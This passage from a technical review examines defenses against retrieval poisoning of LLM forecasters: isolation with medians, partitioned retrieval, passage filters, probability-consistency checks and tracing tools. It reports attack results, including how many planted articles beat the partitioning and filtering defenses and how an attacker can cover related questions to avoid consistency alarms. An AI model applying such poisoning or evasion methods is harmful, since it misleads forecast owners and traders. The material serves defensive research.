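Lu and Zhang tested isolation by making one forecast from each article that passed the relevance filter, plus one from the question alone, and taking the median. In this table, each cell gives the reversal rate and then the average shift for the basic Qwen forecaster:

| Planted articles | All articles read together | One forecast per article |
|---|---|---|
| One arguing for YES | 56%, 0.13 | 18%, 0.03 |
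| Five arguing for YES | 74%, 0.22 | 52%, 0.13 |
| Five arguing against the clean forecast | 69%, 0.29 | 40%, 0.13 |

The defense removed most of the effect of one planted article. Lu and Zhang describe the remaining 18% as noise, although they put the noise at 12% to 13%. Planting five articles still worked because the system made only about seven forecasts per question, and around four came from planted articles. An attacker who controls most of the forecasts controls the median, as in the example with nine forecasts.

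Isolation also improved the clean Brier score, from 0.250 to 0.222. Lu and Zhang attribute this to removing the small model's drift towards yes. The forecaster still did worse than with no news at all, so isolation might not improve a better forecaster in the same way.

### Splitting the archive

Lu and Zhang's system isolates passages only after the search, so an attacker who fills the search results can control most of the forecasts. Zhang and Stadie tested partitioned retrieval, which splits the archive before the search. A fixed rule assigns each passage to one of eight parts. Each of eight runs searches only its own part, and the system reports the median of their forecasts. Adding an article to one part can't push genuine passages out of the search results for the others.

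In their main result, the reversal rate on share questions fell from 82%, when the article was in the context of all eight runs, to 14%, when it was in only one. These are the best cases for the attacker and the defender, respectively. When the systems did their own searching, the gain was much smaller. One planted article reversed 20% of opposing forecasts in an ordinary system of eight runs and 15% in the partitioned one. On ForecastBench questions, the rate fell from 22% for a single-retrieval system to 14%. Re-running the ordinary eight-run system without any article reversed 9%, so the article caused few reversals for the defense to prevent.

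Four articles that told the invented story in different ways raised the partitioned system's reversal rate to 38%. The ordinary system's rate on the same questions was 33%, so partitioning gave no visible protection. If each article is assigned to a part at random, four articles will reach 3.3 of the eight parts on average, and sixteen will reach about seven. In the test with four articles, 36% of the runs retrieved a planted article. A minority of corrupted runs can still move the median across zero if the genuine forecasts are close to it.

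The way the researchers split the archive may have helped the attacker slightly. With a single planted article, 14% of runs retrieved it, but the most possible would be 12.5% if each article reached only one run in eight. Some articles must therefore have reached more than one run, probably because the system cut articles into 220-word passages and assigned each passage separately, while the planted articles on shares were 300 to 500 words long. An owner should assign whole articles to prevent this.

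### Adding the passage filter

The filter that asks a model whether each passage is fabricated removes nearly all invented articles but misses many genuine ones with an altered fact. Zhang and Stadie combined the two defenses by having each of the eight runs filter its own five passages before forecasting. The systems did their own searching in all of these tests:

| Planted in the archive | Reversed, partitioning only | Reversed, with filter | Runs that read a planted article after filtering |
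|---|---|---|---|
| 1 invented article | 15% | 11% | 0.5% |
| 4 invented articles, varied | 38% | 11% | 0.3% |
| 1 altered article | 12% | 6% | 5% |
| 4 altered articles | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| 8 altered articles | 19% | 14% | 24% |
| 16 altered articles | 26% | 18% | 38% |

Against four planted articles, whether invented or altered, the combination kept reversal rates close to the 9% seen in clean re-runs. The filter stopped the invented articles, and too few runs read the altered ones to determine the median. The combination was less effective against sixteen altered copies, when a majority of runs read a planted article on 38% of the questions.

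Zhang and Stadie conclude that sixteen copies beat the combination. They had decided in advance to draw this conclusion if the reversal rate rose by at least ten points from the test with four copies, and it rose by 11, with an interval from 2 to 20. But this test had only 42 questions, and the difference between the 18% reversal rate and the 9% from clean re-runs could be due to chance. The attack did change more decisions than a re-run, 17% compared with 9%. Sixteen copies, the most anyone has tested, therefore have some effect, but a far smaller one than a single invented article has on an undefended model that reads it.

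The defense also affects forecasts when there is no attack. It changed 29% of the ordinary eight-run system's decisions, whereas simply re-running that system would have changed 9%. The proportion of forecasts too small to act on rose from 62% to 76%, and the filter discarded 39% of the genuine passages it read. As with the filter alone, the share forecasts can't show whether the defense reduces accuracy.

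Each forecast takes 48 model calls, 40 to filter passages and eight to forecast. A forecasting call that reads five passages costs about $0.003, and a filter call reads only one, so the total is probably under $0.15, compared with $0.26 for a run of the rebuilt AIA Forecaster. For most owners, the changed decisions will matter more than the fees.

### What isolation loses

Some conclusions require information from two articles. Suppose the question is whether a merger will close by 31 December. One article reports that the companies asked for approval on 20 November, and another that the regulator's review takes 60 days. A model has to read both to infer that the merger will miss the deadline. Xiang and colleagues leave such questions to future work and suggest breaking them into simpler ones. A forecaster that already writes sub-questions could try this by answering each one with isolation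 and then forecasting from the answers.

Isolation also prevents independent evidence from adding up. Suppose a forecast starts at 0.15 and nine articles each report a separate fact that doubles the odds. Together they justify a forecast of 0.99. A run that reads only one article should forecast 0.26, so the median of nine such runs is also 0.26. A correction like the AIA Forecaster's, which pushes forecasts away from 0.5 to offset hedging, would make this worse by turning 0.26 into 0.14.

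One alternative is to start from the forecast without news and multiply the odds by each group's effect, capping each effect. If no group can more than double or halve the odds, nine genuine facts can still bring the forecast to 0.99, while one planted article can at most double the odds. However, nine reports of a single event would count nine times. Neither forecasting study tested a rule like this.

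The hardest loss to avoid is true news that only one outlet has reported. If a newspaper correctly reports that a company has filed for bankruptcy, and only one of the nine groups contains the report, the median moves from 0.18 to at most 0.20. A false report would have the same effect, because the median limits the influence of any single group whether or not its information is correct. Important news usually spreads, and a forecaster with this defense will respond once other outlets confirm the story, but that may be too late for a trader.

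Zhang and Stadie found that partitioning reduced the response to a fresh genuine article by about a third. That figure is hard to interpret, because such an article changed only 22% of decisions in an undefended system, not far above the 18% that changed when they re-ran a single-retrieval forecast. A better test would use genuine reports that moved prices sharply and measure how many hours the defended forecast took to catch up.

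Isolation helps least on obscure questions, where planted text has the least competition. Suppose only three relevant articles exist and nine runs each search a separate part of the sources. At least six runs find nothing useful and answer from general knowledge, so they determine the median and the system ignores its only evidence. If those runs abstain instead, as RobustRAG's do, at most three forecasts are left and two planted articles can take the majority.

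### Isolation on the open web

An archive's owner can split it because they have a list of everything in it and control which part each run searches. A customer of a commercial search service has no such list and can't limit a search to one eighth of the web, since the service ranks results from its whole index. Zhang and Stadie conclude that partitioned retrieval isn't available to the systems that search the web, which were also the ones that found planted articles most often.

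The owner can still isolate the results after the search, as RobustRAG did with pages from Google in its tests. For a forecaster with several agents, software between the agents and the search service could assign each web address to one agent and hide it from the others. This would stop a single page from reaching every agent, but the searches would have to return many more results, because each agent would see only a fraction of them. An attacker can also publish more pages as easily as more articles.

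A stronger version would assign whole sources to agents, so that an attacker with 50 pages on one site would reach only one agent. Zhang and Stadie suggest this for future work but have not tested it. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as one source. An attacker can register several domains, a story from one news agency may appear on hundreds of sites, and Reddit is a single domain with many unrelated authors. The system would have to group pages by who made the claim, using evidence such as shared text, links to the same original report and site ownership records.

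An owner could avoid much of that work by combining isolation with a list of approved publishers. The owner would divide the approved publishers among eight groups and put every other site, including paid press-release wires, in a ninth. An attacker could then corrupt only one of the nine forecasts, no matter how many sites they created, provided that the system checked domains and the approved publishers did not repeat the attacker's story. The drawback is that true news found only on small, unapproved sites could move the median by at most one place in the ranked forecasts.

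The final step must preserve the isolation too. The AIA Forecaster's supervisor runs its own searches, so a planted article could reach it directly and bypass the separation between agents. Even a supervisor that didn't search could pick up a false claim from an agent's written reasoning. The median's guarantee holds only if the final step takes only probabilities from the groups.

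## Checking related forecasts against one another

Detecting an attack by measuring accuracy takes hundreds of resolved questions, but comparing a forecaster's answers to two related questions can reveal some errors immediately. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.85 that Tether will fail by June 30 and 0.20 that it will fail by December 31. A failure by June 30 is also a failure by December 31, so at least one forecast must be wrong. A planted article can cause this kind of contradiction by moving one forecast and not the other. An owner who already limits the influence of each passage can therefore also use these checks to look for attacks that get through.

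### The rules and the arbitrage measure

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned ten rules of probability into automated tests. A language model writes questions related to an existing one, another call checks that the logic holds, and the forecaster answers each question separately. Six of the rules are:

| Rule | What must hold |
|---|---|
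| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of one question get the same probability |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) |
| And | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 |
| And/or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) |

No forecaster satisfies these rules perfectly, so the researchers needed a measure of how badly it breaks them. Their arbitrage measure is the profit a trader could lock in against the forecasts whatever happens. The forecasts serve as opening prices in an automated market. A trader who moves a price from p to q receives ln(q/p) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't, where a negative amount is a loss. For a forecast a on an event and b on its negation, the largest guaranteed profit is

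V = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

With forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, the two square roots are 0.447 and 0.548. They add up to 0.995, which gives a profit of about 0.01, or one cent. Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure.

If both forecasts are 0.85, both square roots are 0.357 and the trader's profit is about $0.67. The trader moves both prices to 0.5, loses $0.53 on the outcome that happens and gains $1.20 on the other. The June and December forecasts for Tether would give a guaranteed profit of about $0.55.

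The measure is stricter for forecasts near 0 and 1. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.10 less than 1, and forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 add up to 0.10 more than 1, but the profit from the first pair is nearly six times as large.

### How often forecasters fail without an attack

Paleka and colleagues tested models that answered from the question alone, without searching for news. The table below shows the failure rates for two of them on questions generated from news articles. The last two columns give the correlation between violation size and Brier score across all the forecasters tested. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters also tended to be less accurate.

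| Rule | GPT-4o-mini fails | o1-mini fails | Correlation, forecasting-site questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 43% | 52% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 27% | 53% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | 10% | 18% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And | 20% | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| And/or | 38% | 57% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Conditional | 88% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |

Consistency under the conditional rule correlates well with accuracy, while the negation rule gives contradictory results on the two sets of questions. Part of the correlation exists because stronger models are both more consistent and more accurate. Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a forecaster that answers 0.5 to every question passes the negation and paraphrase tests.

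These models are old, but newer ones still give inconsistent forecasts. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested GPT-5.1 with web search on recent ForecastBench questions. On prediction-market questions, its mean squared error on the negation rule was 0.077, so its probabilities for an event and its negation typically missed a total of 1 by about 0.28. For example, it might give an event a probability of 0.40 and the negation 0.88. On questions from datasets, such as economic statistics, the typical miss was 0.13.

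Forecasts on nested questions, such as whether a candidate will win by at least 1% or by at least 5%, were much more consistent, with an average violation of about 0.02 between neighboring questions. The true probabilities of these questions usually differ, so small errors can occur without putting the forecasts in the wrong order.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, about a share's return the next day. Their measure is also a guaranteed profit, but in a different unit. It equals the smallest x for which moving every forecast by at most x would make the whole set consistent. It averaged 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. More consistent models were usually more accurate (rank correlation 0.91).

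Some studies report much better consistency. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most models did very well on mutually exclusive outcomes and chains of implications. In *Latent Coherence* (2026), seven models' probabilities for a set of alternatives typically added up to within 0.02 of 1. The way researchers ask the questions may explain part of the difference. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 events into one query, GPT-OSS-120B's inconsistency almost disappeared. A detector should therefore ask each question in a separate session, because a model that sees the questions together can make its answers agree even if one rests on a false report.

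An owner also has to remeasure ordinary inconsistency after changing the model. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) applied Paleka and colleagues' tests to an 8-billion-parameter model before and after training it to forecast. Violations fell by 15% overall, but violations of the negation rule rose by 46%.

### When the check can detect a planted article

Let a and b be the clean forecasts on an event and its negation. Suppose a planted article raises the first by d₁ and lowers the second by d₂. The pair then misses the rule by

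(a + b − 1) + (d₁ − d₂)

The first bracket is ordinary inconsistency, and the second is the inconsistency the article adds. If the article moves both forecasts equally, it adds none. In the Tether example, a system that retrieves the same article for both deadlines might answer 0.85 and 0.88 and pass the check. The check can therefore detect the poisoning only if the article moves some related forecasts more than others, by an amount that is large compared with ordinary inconsistency.

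Yuan and colleagues found that averaging ten runs cut violations of the rule that probabilities must add up to 1 by about 42%. As a rough estimate, this implies that a little under half of the inconsistency is random. The rest recurs in every run, presumably because the model responds differently to the two wordings. Comparing a pair's inconsistency with its inconsistency the day before would cancel the recurring part.

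The table applies these figures to pairs of prediction-market questions. It assumes that ordinary misses follow a bell curve centered on zero and that the article moves only one forecast in the pair. Each alarm goes off for 5% of clean pairs.

| Design | Miss that sets off the alarm | Shift of 0.20 detected | Shift of 0.80 detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run of each question | 0.54 | 11% | 82% |
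| Average of ten runs | 0.42 | 16% | 96% |
| Average of ten runs, compared with the day before | 0.17 | 66% | nearly 100% |

So a single pair of forecasts would catch a jump like the one in the original Tether case but miss most ordinary attacks. The last design looks much better, but its 66% is optimistic because genuine news can also change the recurring part overnight. Andrews and Sarkar found that adding a genuine headline made GPT-OSS-120B considerably less consistent, and so did adding some irrelevant notes, such as one about the user's phone battery. An alarm may therefore mean only that the model was given new text.

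The larger problem is that searches for both questions often find the same planted article. Zhang and Stadie's rebuilt multi-agent systems found the planted article in about 90% of runs. If searches for a related question find it at the same rate, they have only about a 10% chance of missing it, and probably less because similar questions lead to similar searches. The check is therefore weakest on the systems that find planted articles most often.

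The owner can make this check more likely to catch poisoning by choosing related questions that lead to different searches. A negation is a poor choice because it uses almost the same words. For the question about Tether's insolvency, a better choice is whether its dollar-linked token will trade below 90 cents. Insolvency would make that very likely, so forecasts of 0.95 for insolvency and 0.10 for the price drop would be suspicious. Price questions also attract plenty of genuine reports, which planted articles rarely outranked in Zhang and Stadie's tests. However, the token could stay above 90 cents even if Tether were insolvent, so the owner has to decide how large a gap between the forecasts is acceptable.

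Detection also depends on the direction of the attack. If an article raises only the December forecast, from 0.20 to 0.85, while June stays at 0.10, the pair breaks no rule. Rules that require an exact total can catch moves in either direction. For example, in an election with five candidates, an article that raises one candidate's chance from 0.15 to 0.55 pushes the total to 1.40 unless the other forecasts fall. But sets of forecasts that should add up to 1 are also more inconsistent without an attack. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, their totals were typically off by about 0.35 on prediction-market questions.

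### What it costs to cover the related questions

An attacker can try to defeat the check by planting articles for the related questions too. The original article may be enough if a related question negates the first or changes its deadline. Questions on different subjects probably each need their own article. If the owner checks five such questions, the attacker has to publish six articles instead of one.

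The system may not find every extra article the attacker publishes on related questions. If each of five articles has an independent 90% chance of retrieval, the system finds all five in 59% of cases (0.9⁵). On a system where four varied articles give 59% exposure per question, the attacker needs 24 articles for the original question and five related ones, and covers all five related questions only 7% of the time.

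Language models can write the extra pages with little effort, so most of the attacker's work is getting them indexed and ranked. The extra claims also carry a risk for the attacker, because an owner can check a false report of a token's price against an exchange within seconds. Keeping the related questions secret and changing them regularly would force the attacker to guess which ones to cover.

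More checks also bring more false alarms. If each of five independent checks has a 5% false-alarm rate, 23% of clean questions will set off at least one. Even with an overall false-alarm rate of 5% and a detection rate of 66%, about 99% of alarms would be false if attackers had poisoned the sources for one question in 1,000. An alarm therefore justifies investigating a forecast but not discarding it.

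### An experiment to settle it

These detection rates are calculations, because Paleka and colleagues, Yuan and colleagues, and Andrews and Sarkar all measured forecasters without planted articles. A direct test would use a frozen archive and about 450 questions, enough to estimate a false-alarm rate of 5% to within two percentage points. The researcher would write five related questions for each and set the alarm thresholds on a separate set of clean questions. The system would then do its own searching under four conditions:

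- no added article
- a genuine article that moves the main forecast about as far as the planted one does
- one article planted for the main question
- articles planted for the main question and all five related ones

The first condition gives the ordinary false-alarm rate, and the second gives the rate when important news breaks. If the alarm goes off as often for genuine articles as for planted ones, it detects news rather than poisoning. The last two conditions show how much an attacker can reduce detection by covering the related questions. The researcher should also report detection rates by the size of the shift and by how many related questions the planted text reached.

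Zhang and Stadie paid $0.26 per run of the rebuilt AIA Forecaster. At that price, running every question once in every condition would cost about $2,800, and running each ten times about $28,000, so a researcher might try the cheaper single-retrieval systems first.

### Comparison with a market or a crowd

The owner can compare a forecast with a market price or a crowd forecast for the same question. In the original Tether case, this would have flagged the poisoned forecast but not the clean one. The comparison needs no related questions, and an attacker who controls only articles can't set the price directly.

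The weakness of checking forecasts against the market price is that customers pay for a forecaster because it is sometimes more accurate than the market. Suppose a fund trades only when the forecast differs from the price by at least 0.15. An alarm set at 0.15 would go off on every trade, but with an alarm set at 0.40, an attacker could reverse many trades without triggering it. Replacing every unusual forecast with the market price would stop the attack, but customers would then have no reason to buy the forecasts.

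An attacker can also reduce the disagreement between a forecast and the market. Suppose the market probability is 0.30, but the forecaster has found good evidence for 0.60. A planted article that discredits this evidence might bring the forecast down to 0.32. The customer would lose a valuable forecast, but the comparison would look better because the forecast would be closer to the market.

The owner learns more by asking why the forecast differs from the market's. A forecaster may reasonably beat the market by combining many public facts more carefully, but it is less likely to be the only one to notice a public report of a huge fine. If one new article moves the forecast by 0.5 and an active market doesn't react within a few hours, the owner should check that article before anyone trades. This test works poorly in a market with few traders, and many private questions have no market at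 all. A crowd forecast may also be days old.

The outside forecast must also be independent. Yuan and colleagues blocked prediction-market sites from their forecaster's searches to keep later information out of the test. An owner who uses market prices as a check has a similar reason to block these sites, because a forecaster that has read the price may copy it. Even then, the price may not be independent, because traders may have read the same false report as the forecaster.

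### Finding the article after an alarm

Adjusting the forecasts until they agree doesn't correct them. Averaging Tether forecasts of 0.85 and 0.20 gives 0.525 for both, which leaves the first too high and makes the second less accurate. Yuan and colleagues' method is more careful because a trained model revises the related forecasts using the reasoning behind all of them. It improved the Brier score by 9% and cut violations by 82% to 90%, but they didn't test it with planted articles. An owner who uses it should run the alarm on the original forecasts, since the revision removes the contradictions the alarm detects.

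The owner should instead repeat the forecast with each passage left out in turn, keeping the others fixed. If leaving out one article takes the June forecast from 0.85 to 0.14, that article caused the jump. Forecasts vary from run to run, so the owner should average several for each version. With ten passages and ten runs of each version, including the full set, this takes 110 forecasts, which would cost about 33 cents at $0.003 each.

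Removing one passage at a time can fail to reveal a group of planted articles. In Lu and Zhang's tests, each article after the first added so little that removing one of five would change the forecast by less than the ordinary difference between two runs. The owner should also remove all the articles that make the same claim at once, and run the forecast with each article alone. For a multi-agent system that has read dozens of passages, it may be quicker to remove half of them, see whether the jump disappears, and keep halving the group that causes it.

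*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) automates a search of this kind for factual questions. Its system, RAGForensics, starts when a user reports a wrong answer. It retrieves the top five texts and asks a language model whether each one supports that answer, regardless of whether the text is true. It removes the texts that do and retrieves replacements until it has five that don't. If the owner then asks the question again and gets the same wrong answer, the planted texts were not the cause.

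Across three attacks and three sets of questions, RAGForensics missed at most 3.2% of planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of genuine ones. Asking the answering model which texts it had used missed up to a third of the planted texts. When attackers inserted the correct answer to disguise their texts, RAGForensics still missed fewer than 5%.

RAGForensics needs changes before it can trace a poisoned forecast to planted articles. Few genuine texts support a wrong fact, but many genuine articles may support a high probability. The method would probably flag those too, and removing them all would lower the forecast even if nobody had planted an article. Its final step would therefore indicate an attack whenever the flagged articles had affected the forecast. The owner could still use the method to choose which articles to leave out one at a time.

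*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, a system that detects attacks without needing a report of a wrong answer. TRACE uses the model's internal calculations to measure how strongly each word in a retrieved text affects the start of an answer. It looks for influential words that recur across texts, then repeats the measurement with those words as the target. In a balanced setting, it detected 88% of attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of clean questions. On 17 questions for which at least three genuine texts supported the correct answer, the false-alarm rate was 39%.

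News articles about one event often repeat the same important words, so the higher rate may be the better guide for forecasts. The balanced setting requires a word to be influential in at least four of the five texts, so a single planted article would usually go undetected. TRACE also needs access to the model's parameters.

Leaving passages out or tracing influential words cannot show that an article is false, because a true report of a bankruptcy should also change the forecast sharply. The owner still has to trace the claim to its original source and check it there. If the article turns out to be planted, the owner should remove it and other articles making the same claim, search the system's logs for every forecast that used any of them, and rerun those forecasts, including the ones that never set off an alarm.
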